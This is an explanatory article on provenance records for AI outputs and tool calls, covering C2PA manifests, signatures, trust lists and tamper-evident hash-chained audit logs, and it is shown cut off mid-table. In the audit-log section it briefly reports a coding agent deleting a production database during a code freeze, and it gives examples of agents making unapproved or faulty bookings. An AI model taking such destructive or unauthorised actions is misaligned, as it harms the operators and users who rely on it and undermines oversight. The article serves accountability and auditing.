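# Provenance and audit records for AI outputs and tool calls: separate logs or embedded metadata

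## What a provenance record contains and where it can be kept

A provenance record is a written statement of where an AI output, or a result that a tool returned to the model, came from and what happened to it along the way. AI systems produce text, charts and speech, and many also query databases, open web pages, run programs and send messages. Someone reading a paragraph later may want to know whether a person or a model wrote it. A risk officer may need the exact version of the model, the data it drew on, and the name of whoever allowed it to see that data.

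*PROV-DM* (2013), the provenance standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines provenance as a record of who and what had a part in making, shaping or delivering an item, which may be data or a physical object. The record covers people and organisations as well as the things they used and the steps they took. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a paper on an open-source research assistant, reduces this to a question about any file the assistant produces: "where did this come from, and could it be obtained again?" Much of the information attached to a file is not provenance. For example, W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) notes that an image's size is metadata but not provenance.

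Suppose a shipping firm lets customers ask an AI assistant questions, and one customer asks how long ships are waiting at Rotterdam. The model makes two tool calls, which are requests to run a program, query a service or change something outside the model. One queries the firm's database of port delays, and the other fetches a web page where the port has posted a strike notice. The harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, carries out both calls and returns the results. The customer gets a paragraph, a chart and a spoken summary, all giving an average wait of four days. She forwards the chart to a colleague at another company. A month later she complains that the true figure was nine days, and the firm's auditor has to find out whether the error came from the database, the web page or the model.

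The auditor will start from audit records, each of which describes one event in a running account of what a system and its users did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the whole account an *audit trail*, which its glossary defines as a chronological record detailed enough for someone to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from inception to result. A NIST security control, as worded on Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page, requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved.

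A provenance record traces an item back through its history, while an audit trail records events on a system as they happen. The two overlap a good deal. The database query belongs in both, because the chart came from it and it was an event on the shipping firm's systems. If the assistant's first attempt at the query had failed for lack of a password, that attempt would belong only in the audit trail, because nothing in the chart came from it. If the colleague crops the chart, the cropping is part of the chart's provenance but will never appear in the firm's audit trail.

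### The fields

There is no common schema for these records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, lists a unified schema among the open problems. But the existing proposals are similar enough to draw up a list of contents, which the table fills in for the firm's answer and its database query.

| Record of | Field | Entry in the shipping example |
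|---|---|---|
| An output | Model and version | The provider, the model's name and the exact release that served the customer |
| | Instructions | The firm's standing prompt and the customer's question |
| | Settings | Temperature (which governs how varied the wording is) and the tools available |
| | Inputs | Earlier messages and any file the customer attached |
| | Tool results used | The delay figures and the text of the strike notice |
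| | Time | When the model produced the answer |
| | Operator | The shipping firm |
| A tool call | Tool | The database connector and its version |
| | Arguments | The code for Rotterdam and a range of dates |
| | Identity and permission | The assistant's account, with read-only access, acting for this customer |
| | Result | The rows that came back, or the error |
| | Effect | None, since the query only read data |

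Model versions and settings matter when something goes wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which fine-tuned version was serving that channel, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and who approved the deployment. Ojewale and colleagues argue that in many real deployments these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They therefore want human approvals and waivers recorded in the same log as the technical events.

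A given system may not capture everything on the list. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and parameters each time an agent calls a model. Its scheme has room for the version-control state of models and tools, but the first implementation stores only an identifier and a name for the agent itself. With a name but no version, the shipping firm's auditor would have to guess a month later which version of the agent had run.

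For tool calls, Wang and colleagues list the tool, its schema (the formal description of the arguments it accepts), the argument values, the result, and whatever later used the result. They also cover permissions and errors. They separate the call from its output, which a plain log puts on the same line. The call is an event with an actor and a time, while the output is content that can be compared with other content. This distinction matters in the complaint about the nine days because the auditor can confirm that the query ran but still has to compare the rows it returned with the number in the chart.

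The effect is probably the easiest field to forget, because many calls only read data. If the assistant had rebooked a container, the result would be a confirmation message and the effect would be a container on a different ship. Either can happen without the other, which is a good reason to record them separately.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

Anyone can write a provenance record, so a reader needs a way to check that it still matches the file and to find out who vouches for it. Most of these checks rely on four cryptographic tools.

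- A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file, and that in practice comes out different if even one byte of the file changes. *Example:* the colleague hashes his copy of the chart, gets a different string from the one in the record, and knows that his copy is not the same file.
- A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a hash with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *Example:* the firm signs the chart's hash, and the colleague's software confirms that the holder of the firm's private key signed this very chart.
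- A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that the reader's software already trusts, that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. *Example:* the certificate connects the public key to the shipping firm, so an impostor who merely types the firm's name into a record fails the check.
- A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an outside service that a particular hash existed at a particular moment. *Example:* a timestamp from the morning of the customer's question rules out that somebody at the firm drew the chart after her complaint.

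The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes *Content Credentials*, a technical specification for signed provenance records in media files. The specification bases trust in a record on the signer's identity. The signer's certificate eventually expires, but a trusted timestamp lets software check years later whether it was valid at the time of signing.

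These measures protect the record and the file only against later changes. A matching hash proves only that nothing has changed since the record was made, as *K-Dense BYOK* notes, while a mismatch proves that something has. C2PA (2025) likewise states that it does not judge whether the provenance data in a file is true. If the database held the wrong delay, the firm can still sign a chart that shows it.

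### A common vocabulary

Records from several organisations are hard to combine if each uses its own terms. The W3C's PROV model supplies shared terms, built on three types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a car. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. An agent can be a person, a company or a spelling checker, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

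In these terms, plotting the shipping chart is an activity that used the delay figures and generated the chart. The assistant carried it out as an agent acting on behalf of the firm. Under W3C's definition of delegation, the firm keeps some responsibility for the outcome. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the same scheme to longer chains, in which a subagent issues the tool call on behalf of an orchestrating agent, which acts on behalf of people.

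The primer gives an example similar to the shipping case. A blogger, Betty, spots what she thinks is an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance shows that one step grouped a government dataset by region, that another drew the chart from the grouped data, and that Derek was involved in both steps on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc. Betty can now look for the mistake in the dataset, the grouping or the drawing. The newspaper, the chart company and the government agency each supply part of this account under their own identifiers, and the parts can still be linked.

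An activity can use an entity without its product deriving from that entity. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. This distinction needs care when a model does the work. The harness can record that the strike notice went into the model's input, but it is harder to establish whether the notice shaped the paragraph. According to Wang and colleagues, logging can't establish this, however detailed it is. Someone would have to run the model again without the notice, or track the flow of information through the run.

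PROV leaves several things to its users. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on tamper-evident records of agent runs, notes that PROV has no entity types specific to AI. Souza and colleagues add classes for AI agents, tool executions and model invocations. PROV also doesn't decide between conflicting accounts. *The PROV Data Model*, in the documentation for the prov software library, states that PROV records what somebody asserts, so two people can contradict each other in valid PROV. PROV doesn't settle where the record should be kept either, and W3C mentions both publishing provenance and embedding it alongside the data.

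### Four places to keep it

The record can be stored inside the file. A customer who forwards the chart then forwards its provenance too, unless a program strips it out along the way. C2PA's manifest, a signed bundle of statements about a file, can be embedded this way.

The record can also be kept in a companion file next to the output. This helps with formats that have no room for a record. An older edition of C2PA's guidance lists text and XML as cases for keeping manifests outside the file, so the firm's paragraph might need a companion file. However, anyone who pastes the paragraph into an email leaves that file behind.

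A third option is a separate log, a time-ordered store of records kept apart from the outputs and linked to them by an identifier or a hash. Ojewale and colleagues propose a log that software can only add to, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one (a hash chain). Their sample code for a live service stores hashes of each request and response, the response time, and optionally a short preview. The log can therefore refer to a customer's question without containing its text.

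Finally, the record can be kept in a separate store and looked up from the output, which makes it a linked record. The reader's software can find the matching entry using a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content, or a fingerprint, which is computed from the content without altering it. A web address in the file's metadata can also link to the record, and C2PA's guidance allows this in place of an embedded record where file size matters. This link is more fragile because a program that strips the metadata also removes the address.

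Size is a reason to keep at least part of the record outside the output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes workflows with dozens of calls, several subagents and thousands of retrieved documents, whose provenance graphs are hard to query quickly. Attaching a graph that large to a chart would be impractical, but the firm can easily put a short signed statement in the chart and keep the rest in its log.

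### Two readers and three positions

The information a provenance record should contain depends largely on who will read it. The colleague at the other company has only the chart. He would like to know whether an AI system made it, who vouches for it, and whether anyone has altered it since, but he cannot query the firm's log and may never have heard of the firm. The auditor has access to the firm's systems and would gain very little from a line confirming that a model generated the chart. To audit the complaint, the auditor needs the query's arguments, the rows it returned, the model version, the permissions, and the attempts that failed.

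C2PA's minimum record suits readers outside the organization. According to C2PA's guidance, every standard manifest must record whether someone created the file from scratch, including with an AI model, or opened an existing file to edit it. The guidance also lets a creator keep a detailed manifest for internal cataloguing and give the public an updated one with C2PA's redactions applied. The shipping firm would have good reason to do the same, because the customer's question, the firm's standing instructions and its database rows may all be confidential.

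Designers who start from these needs arrive at three positions.

Supporters of embedding the record argue that it should travel with the output because the people who most need it may have no other information about the output. A signature lets them check the record without asking the operator for anything.

Proponents of separate logs argue that the record should be kept with the system that acted, where it can cover every tool call, approval and failure, including those that left no trace in any output. Tamper-evident storage then lets an auditor detect later changes to the record.

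Proponents of linking a marked output to a stored record argue that embedded metadata is lost too easily and that outsiders can't access a log on its own. A watermark or fingerprint can link an altered copy of the output to a fuller stored record.

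## The case for embedding the record in the output

Supporters of embedding mainly argue that it helps readers like the colleague, who has only the shipping chart. His software can check a record inside the image file without an internet connection or help from the firm. This matters most when the firm does not want to answer, has deleted its logs, or has gone out of business.

The design goals of the C2PA standard include letting readers check provenance offline from the file alone and preserving the history as the file passes from one tool to the next. The standard is opt-in, and C2PA strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain provenance data is included. The reader therefore depends on the operator having signed something useful.

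### How software builds a manifest

C2PA updates the standard often. Version 2.3 came out in January 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April with a new way to describe the AI model behind a file. C2PA dates version 2.5 to October.

In version 2.3, the program that writes a manifest (the claim generator) starts with assertions, which are blocks of data that each hold one statement about the file, such as which program created it and when. It then writes a claim that lists each assertion's address and hash, and signs the claim with the signer's private key.

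One signature protects the whole record. If someone changes the model's name in an assertion, the assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the hash in the claim, the signature fails.

The claim has two lists of assertions. The signer takes responsibility for "created" assertions. "Gathered" assertions come from somewhere else, and C2PA does not attribute them to the signer. If the customer typed her own title for the chart, the firm could include it as a gathered assertion without vouching for it.

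The manifest also needs a connection to the chart, or anyone could move it to another image. C2PA calls this a hard binding, and it consists of one or more cryptographic hashes of the file. Every standard manifest has exactly one hard binding assertion. For formats such as PNG and JPEG, C2PA recommends hashing the named blocks that make up the file. For formats without such blocks, the generator can hash a range of bytes.

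The manifest has to contain a hash of the file that contains it, so the generator leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. For a JPEG, it can embed a draft manifest with blank space, work out where the manifest begins and ends, and then fill in the real positions, hashes and signature. C2PA recommends reserving 25 kilobytes for the signature at first. If the signature doesn't fit, the generator has to start again with more space.

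If possible, the generator also gets a trusted timestamp for the signature. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or the issuing authority revokes it.

### A manifest for the chart

Suppose the assistant produces the chart as a PNG and the firm signs it. A simplified manifest might look like this, with the identifiers shortened and the hashes replaced by descriptions.

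```json
{
  "assertions": {
    "c2pa.actions.v2": {
      "action": "c2pa.created",
      "when": "2026-09-07T09:14:00Z",
      "softwareAgent": { "name": "Port Assistant", "version": "3.1" },
      "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
      "parameters": { "relatedAssertions": ["c2pa.ai-disclosure"] }
    },
    "c2pa.ai-disclosure": {
      "modelType": "c2pa.types.model.huggingface.transformers",
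      "modelName": "ExampleModel 4",
      "modelIdentifier": "example-model-4-release-12",
      "contentProfile": { "humanOversightLevel": "prompt_guided" }
    },
    "c2pa.ingredient.v3": {
      "dc:title": "Delay figures for Rotterdam",
      "relationship": "inputTo",
      "data": "address and hash of the embedded figures"
    },
    "c2pa.hash.boxes": "hashes of the blocks of the PNG file"
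  },
  "claim": {
    "claim_generator_info": { "name": "Port Assistant Signer" },
    "created_assertions": "address and hash of each assertion above"
  },
  "signature": "the firm's signature on the claim"
}
```

The first assertion records the time of creation, the AI tool, and a source type, which is the minimum for a new AI-generated file according to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026). The source type comes from a vocabulary kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The value used here is for files that a trained model made entirely, without existing media as its main input. It suits a picture from an image generator better than a chart that an ordinary plotting program drew on a model's instructions, but C2PA's other two values for generative AI are for composites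 and AI-enhanced media, so the firm would probably use this one for the chart too.

The second assertion is the AI disclosure that C2PA added in version 2.4. It requires only the model's type, while the name and identifier, which the auditor would care about much more, are optional. The assertion can also record how closely people were involved, and Google (2026) lists three values for this in a published schema: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated.

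Another optional field gives the scientific subject of the content. Google's schema puts this field inside the content profile, but C2PA's example puts it outside. The discrepancy is minor, but a program written for one layout could miss the field in the other.

The third assertion records the delay figures as an input. C2PA suggests recording every model input this way, with a separate entry for each prompt, reference image and group of settings. This could help with the complaint about the nine days, because if the embedded figures average nine days and the chart shows four, the mistake happened after the database query. The firm could embed the customer's question too, although C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data.

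The manifest has no entry for the failed login, the assistant's permissions or the exact arguments of the query. But C2PA allows custom fields in an action's parameters, so the firm could help the auditor, though not the colleague, by adding the number of the matching entry in its own log.

### How the record carries earlier history

When the colleague crops the chart in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor writes a second manifest. Its first action records that the editor opened an existing file and identifies the original chart as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for any earlier file used to make the present one. The next action records the crop. The editor should also copy the firm's manifest into the cropped file, which then contains two manifests from two signers.

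An ingredient can relate to the new file in three ways. It can be the parent, as here, or a component, as when someone places the chart in a larger infographic. It can also be an input to a process such as running a model, which is how the example manifest treats the delay figures. If an AI tool changes only part of an image, C2PA recommends that the action record the area as a rectangle, circle or polygon, so a viewer can highlight it.

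This history is limited because only the newest manifest's hard binding can still match the file. The firm's manifest contains hashes of the uncropped chart, which somebody who receives only the cropped version cannot check. That person has to trust that the editor checked the original when opening it. C2PA has required validation of ingredients since version 2.1, published in September 2024, but a reader at the end of a long chain of edits still has to trust every editor in the chain.

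An editor can also redact assertions from an ingredient's manifest. C2PA requires the new claim to list the address of each removed assertion. The address includes the assertion's label, so a reader can see what type of information is missing. Editors may not redact the list of actions or the hard binding. The shipping firm could therefore remove the customer's question from the public copy of the chart, but not the statement that an AI model made the chart.

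### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that checks manifests for a reader. C2PA's specification sets out the checks in this order:

1. The validator finds the active manifest, which is the last one in the file's store.
2. It finds the claim in that manifest and validates it.
3. It checks the signature on the claim and the certificate behind it.
4. It checks the timestamp, if there is one.
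5. It checks whether the issuing authority has revoked the certificate.
6. It checks the assertions, including whether their hashes match those in the claim.
7. It checks the ingredients. An ingredient without a manifest gets the status "unknown provenance" and does not count as a failure.
8. It hashes the file again and compares the result with the hard binding.

Different kinds of tampering cause different checks to fail. If somebody repaints the "4" on the chart as a "9" and leaves the manifest alone, the first seven checks pass and the last one fails. If somebody changes the model's name in the disclosure, the sixth check fails.

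A more careful forger would delete the manifest, write a new one and sign it himself. Every hash would then match, and only the signer's identity would be wrong. For this reason, C2PA has distinguished valid from trusted manifests since version 2.1. A valid manifest is intact and correctly signed, and a trusted one also has a signer whose certificate comes from an authority on a recognised list.

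### Whose signature counts

C2PA maintains the C2PA Trust List, its main list of certificate authorities, and a separate list of timestamping authorities. Authorities on the main list issue certificates to hardware and software products, which use them to sign claims. In version 2.2 of its specification, C2PA restricted the main list to certificates that an authority has marked specifically for signing claims.

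The conformance programme is supposed to make the list meaningful. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes it as a formal way to ensure that products using the standard are secure and work together, and compares it to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification. C2PA soft-launched the programme in June 2025 and now takes submissions from software developers, device makers and certificate authorities. In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the initiative points readers to a public directory of products that have passed. Adobe, which sells signing tools, founded the initiative, so the initiative's optimism about the programme is unsurprising.

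Before the programme existed, C2PA ran an interim trust list. Quinn (2025), in slides for IPTC, said C2PA would freeze that list on January 1, 2026. Products can keep signing with their old certificates until these expire, and files they sign before then will always count as valid under the older trust model. Quinn also encourages software makers to show readers which of the two lists a signature relies on.

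As of mid-2026, Leica, Nikon and Canon, which all sell cameras that sign photographs, were not taking part in the conformance programme. Software that follows the official list may not trust their signatures, even though the manufacturers' own systems accept them. Likewise, for its signatures to count as trusted, the shipping firm would have to get its own signing software through the programme or use a product that had already passed. If it used another company's product, the signature might well name the supplier instead of the firm.

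### Which AI services sign their outputs

C2PA claims that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. That number covers every kind of use. The table shows where some of the larger AI services stood in autumn 2026.

| Service | Signing since | Conformance programme | Trust list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | March 2023 | No | Interim |
| Microsoft Designer | September 2023 | No | Interim |
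| Stability AI | November 2023 | Yes | Official |
| ChatGPT and DALL-E | February 2024 | Yes | Official |
| ElevenLabs | July 2024 | No | Interim |
| Amazon Titan Image Generator | September 2024 | Yes | Interim |
| Google Gemini | August 2025 | Yes | Official |
| Grok Imagine | April 2026 | No | None |
| Claude | September 2026 | No | None |

Most of the best-known services now sign at least some of what they generate, but a strict validator would recognise only some of these services as signers. A signed image from Claude or Grok could pass every hash check and still come from a signer that the validator doesn't recognise.

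These services also leave out much of what the standard allows. None of those in the table uses the AI disclosure assertion, though Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, does supply a model name. In theory, the colleague could learn from the chart which model made it and what data went in, but he would more likely learn that a particular company's AI tool made it on a particular date. This is useful to him, but it is much less information than the manifest above contains.

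### Platforms that remove the record

An embedded record is useful only while it stays in the file. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the manifest. Social networks routinely recompress uploaded images, which often strips the metadata, and resizing a file can strip it too. C2PA acknowledges that a file can lose its manifest in this way.

People can also remove the record on purpose. This requires no key and little skill, and the remaining file looks like any other file without a manifest. Someone who wants to pass off AI output as human work has an obvious reason to do it. In a 2025 commentary for the RAND Corporation, Locker, Heitzenrater and Helmus raised the opposite danger, that a public figure could strip the manifest from a genuine but incriminating video and then call it a fake.

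Supporters reply that the companies that handle files are starting to cooperate. Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver content for many websites, added support for Content Credentials in 2025. LinkedIn reads manifests and shows users whether AI made or edited an image, which tool was used and who issued the credential. TikTok, Meta, YouTube and Pinterest display shorter labels. TikTok also joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026.

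This reply is only partly convincing. A platform's label is its own summary of the record. If the platform discards the manifest after reading it, users lose the ability to check the signature themselves, which was the main attraction of embedding. The label also disappears when somebody downloads the image and posts it elsewhere.

Whether an embedded record survives depends on how the file travels. When the shipping chart went from one company to another, the manifest almost certainly arrived intact if the customer attached the original file to an email, but not if she pasted a screenshot into a chat. Embedding seems well suited to attachments, archives and downloads from a publisher's own site, and poorly suited to social media. In all of these settings, a missing manifest is very weak evidence of anything. The usual remedy for stripped files is a linked record, which means no longer relying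 on embedding alone.

### Valid signatures on false statements

A correctly signed file can still mislead, as the BBC found in 2024. That March, BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, launched a feature that used Content Credentials to show where the media in its news stories came from. The cryptography did not fail, but outside analysts then showed that one featured video, about gang violence in Haiti, had gunfire from another recording dubbed over it. The BBC published a correction later that month and muted the passage.

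Supporters reply that C2PA never claimed to detect falsehoods, and that a signature is still very useful because the signer can't easily deny responsibility later. C2PA defines fairly precisely what a signer is responsible for. For example, a signer vouches for a photo's GPS location if it puts the location in a created assertion, but not if the camera just writes it into the photo's ordinary metadata, even if the hard binding covers that metadata.

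The shipping chart shows how narrow this responsibility can be. The firm's manifest records that its assistant made the chart and that certain figures went in. The four-day wait for ships at Rotterdam appears only in the picture, which the manifest protects from changes but does not certify as accurate. A colleague who sees a "verified" badge next to the chart could easily think the four-day figure had been checked.

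*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) warns that C2PA may mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too soon. This problem is serious, though it seems to be more one of presentation than of cryptography.

### Gaps in the specification

Golaszewski and colleagues also criticise the C2PA standard itself. They consider it promising but advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

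If a thief steals the shipping firm's private key, he can sign fake charts in the firm's name until the certificate authority revokes the certificate. Revocation works only if validators check for it, and Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA's rules have not required strict checks, so a stolen key can stay trusted by default. Version 2.3 recommends that a claim generator fetch proof of the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, where the certificate supports this, but a thief can ignore the recommendation.

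The problem weakens one of the main arguments for embedding, which is that the record can be checked offline. The file can store a status report from the moment of signing, which can be read anywhere. But if the firm discovers the theft a week later, a validator with no connection cannot get the updated status. The colleague's check therefore cannot both work entirely offline and take account of recent revocations.

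Another weakness is that the hash doesn't cover the whole file. The generator has to exclude the manifest's own bytes, and the rules allow it to exclude other parts too. David Buchanan, a security researcher, has described how a dishonest signer could exploit this. The signer excludes part of the file from the hash, obtains a trusted timestamp, and replaces that part later. The signature and timestamp remain valid because neither covered the replaced bytes. The shipping firm could in principle produce a chart after the complaint that carries a timestamp from before it.

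C2PA was aware of the general risk. It advises using a single excluded range where possible, and it requires generators to ensure that changes to excluded data cannot alter how software interprets the file. These rules offer reasonable protection against outsiders but do little about a dishonest signer, who controls the generator. C2PA made exclusions more flexible in version 2.2, which let generators exclude ordinary metadata sections and extended exclusions to the block-based hashes that suit PNG files. This flexibility has legitimate uses, such as correcting a caption without invalidating the manifest, but it gives validators more to watch for.

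C2PA responds that it fixes problems as people report them. According to C2PA, version 2.1 addressed every security vulnerability publicly disclosed by then, and version 2.2 clarified the rules on revocation and timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues published their criticism almost a year after version 2.2, so these changes evidently didn't satisfy them.

The advice about high-stakes uses seems sensible for now. A signed manifest is enough to show a colleague which company's assistant drew a chart, but if the customer sued over the nine days, a court should want more evidence.

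### When the signing device is compromised

Even a perfect specification would depend on signers signing only what they should. In August 2025, Nikon released a software update that let one of its cameras sign photographs. Within days, a user found a way to combine an unauthenticated image with a genuine photo and get a valid signature on the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates.

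A year later, Buchanan showed that an attacker with full control of an Android phone can make its secure hardware sign fabricated images without extracting the key. Google recognised the vulnerability but classed a fix as infeasible.

Supporters can point out that Nikon's problem came to light quickly and that revocation was available as a remedy. Revocation is a blunt remedy, though, because a validator cannot separate forged pictures from honest ones signed under the same certificate. Supporters can also point to the conformance programme. Adobe's *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises* cites Google's Pixel 10, which reached the programme's top security tier, as a sign that the technology is ready for wide use. But a security tier describes the product as designed and can't guarantee the condition of a particular phone after its owner has tampered with it.

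Signing keys are easier to protect in an AI service than in a camera. A camera's owner may want to forge a picture and can take the device apart at home, whereas an AI company keeps its key on its own servers, away from the users who ask for images. The equivalent attack would be to get the signing service to sign a file it shouldn't. If the shipping firm's service signed any image that an employee or another program submitted, it could attach a valid manifest to a chart that the assistant never drew. The colleague could not detect this from the file. Somebody would have to compare the chart with the firm's own records of what the assistant produced.

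## The case for a separate tamper-evident log

Supporters of a separate log are concerned first with the firm's own records. They don't object to signing charts, but a manifest describes only one output, and many of an AI agent's mistakes happen between outputs or never produce one.

### Actions that leave no file

Suppose the shipping firm now lets its assistant rebook containers. A customer asks it to help a load of frozen fish avoid the queue at Rotterdam. The assistant reads the strike notice, finds space on a ship that calls at Antwerp, asks the duty manager for approval and moves the container. Nobody checks whether the new ship can keep a container cold, and the fish spoils.

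In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue that long-running agents mostly fail through a wrong sequence of actions, each reasonable-looking by itself, rather than through a wrong answer. To find the fault, an investigator needs to know what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom it consulted, and what environment the command ran in. One of their examples is a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze in 2025.

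The rebooking also leaves nothing to attach a manifest to. If the duty manager had refused, the booking tool would not even have sent a confirmation message, and the only record of the refusal would be in a log.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore list approvals and refusals among the events that need records. They also want investigators to be able to find cases where an agent should have asked a person and didn't. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that he can't cancel. The ticket may well name the airline, but it won't show which of the three agents got the request wrong.

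### Approvals beside technical events

Ojewale and colleagues want approvals recorded in the same log as technical events, partly because the usual records are incomplete. A model card, the standard summary of a model's abilities and limits, describes the model at a single point in time, and experiment trackers often omit who approved a change and on what conditions.

The log records three kinds of human decision. An approval authorises something, such as a wider release. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, within a set time or scope. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that the firm has a licence for its data. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the scope and any supporting documents.

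Because these entries are in the same sequence as the technical ones, an auditor or a piece of software can check whether a new version went live before or after somebody approved it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stricter profiles for high-risk uses that require an approval for every completed deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues also describe a hypothetical hospital group whose assistant drafts visit notes. After some months, its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. The office needs to know which version of the assistant and which templates were in use, how often doctors accepted the drafts with few changes, and what approvals came with the wider rollout. The log could supply most of this, but it couldn't show that the assistant caused the delays because, as Ojewale and colleagues accept, a log establishes the order of events but not their causes.

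### Debugging traces and audit logs

Many developers already record what their agents do, using products such as LangSmith and Langfuse or the OpenTelemetry standard. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider these traces useful for debugging but inadequate for disputes. The same party writes them, reads them and can change them. An engineer looking for a bug has no reason to falsify his own trace, but the duty manager who approved the rebooking might have one.

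The contents differ as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in simulated logs and looked for the guardrail check (an automatic test of a proposed action against the operator's rules) that applied to it. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search for the agent's delegated task returned 13, again with only one correct. When each kind of information had its own field, both searches returned only the correct entry. This is good evidence for structured logs over plain text, but a mature debugging product with searchable fields might do just as well. The stronger argument for an audit log is that someone other than its owner can check it for changes.

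### How a hash chain works

In this simplified extract from the firm's log, with shortened hashes, the "prev_hash" field links each entry to the one before it.

```json
{"event_id": 41, "event_type": "ToolCall", "actor": "port-assistant",
 "details": "search for ships with free space",
 "prev_hash": "7c1e", "curr_hash": "a90b"}
{"event_id": 42, "event_type": "Approval", "actor": "duty-manager",
 "details": "move container 17 to the Antwerp ship",
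 "prev_hash": "a90b", "curr_hash": "e3d4"}
{"event_id": 43, "event_type": "ToolCall", "actor": "port-assistant",
 "details": "rebook container 17",
 "prev_hash": "e3d4", "curr_hash": "51f8"}
```

If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the hash of each entry is

$$h_i = H(e_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

where the two bars mean joining one string to the other. The first entry has no predecessor, so the sample code from Ojewale and colleagues uses a fixed word in its place.

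Suppose the duty manager edits entry 42 after the fish spoils, so that he appears to have approved the move only if the ship had refrigerated space. The entry's hash is no longer e3d4. If he corrects the recorded hash too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 43. He can change that copy, but then the hash of entry 43 changes, and so on to the end of the log.

The scheme has two weak points. No later entry contains the hash of the last one, so the manager can edit or delete that entry without breaking the chain. And if he has write access to the whole log, he can quickly recompute every hash after entry 42. The result is a fork, a second version of the log that shares its beginning with the original and has no broken links. With a hash chain alone, somebody can detect a thorough rewrite only if they kept a later hash from the original.

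For the hashes to match, every program must also write an event in exactly the same way. JSON, the text format in the extract, allows fields in any order, so two programs can write the same event differently and get different hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that has fixed rules for order and numbers. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a position paper on anchoring agent records in a blockchain, Brömme (2026) instead points to a standard that fixes the order and notation of JSON.

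### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check entry 42 against the end of the chain, an auditor needs every entry in between. This is slow in a long log and may expose other customers' activity. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes of a batch in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

With four entries, A to D, the calculation is

$$h_{AB} = H(h_A \parallel h_B), \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C \parallel h_D), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{AB} \parallel h_{CD})$$

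To prove that C belongs to the batch, the firm gives the auditor C and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes $h_D$ and $h_{AB}$. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with $h_D$ to get $h_{CD}$, and combines that with $h_{AB}$. If the result equals the root, C was in the batch when the firm computed the root. The auditor can check this without seeing A, B or D.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a batch of $n$ entries contains $\log_2 n$ hashes, rounded up. For a batch of 100, that is 7 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 224 bytes, compared with 3,200 bytes for a list of all 100 hashes. A proof for a batch of a million entries would take up 640 bytes.

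Bindschaedler and colleagues call a batch an epoch, and they chain the epochs together:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

Here $M_t$ is the root of the Merkle tree for epoch $t$, and $R_t$ is the epoch root, which also depends on all earlier epochs. If somebody removes a whole epoch, the next epoch root no longer matches. But an event that never reached the log causes no mismatch, so it needs other remedies.

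### Anchoring

If the manager can rewrite the chain, he can also rebuild the tree. Anchoring makes this detectable by placing a copy of the root with a party or system the firm doesn't control. A rewritten log produces a different root, which won't match the outside copy. The copy reveals nothing about the events, because it is only a 32-byte hash.

An anchor also gives a latest possible date for every entry it covers. Brömme stresses that this date is not the time of the event, and that the order of anchors can mislead. If several agents submit anchors to a blockchain at once, fees and network delays may affect which one arrives first, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.

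The table compares five arrangements, following Bindschaedler and colleagues. A transparency log is a public log that its keeper can only add to, like the ones browsers use to monitor website certificates.

| Anchor | What a verifier must trust | Who can verify | Prior agreement | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The operator | The operator | Not applicable | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Anyone with the public key | On the signer | Negligible |
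| Transparency log | The log's keeper | Anyone with a proof | On which log to use | Low |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Anyone with its certificate | On which authority to use | Low |
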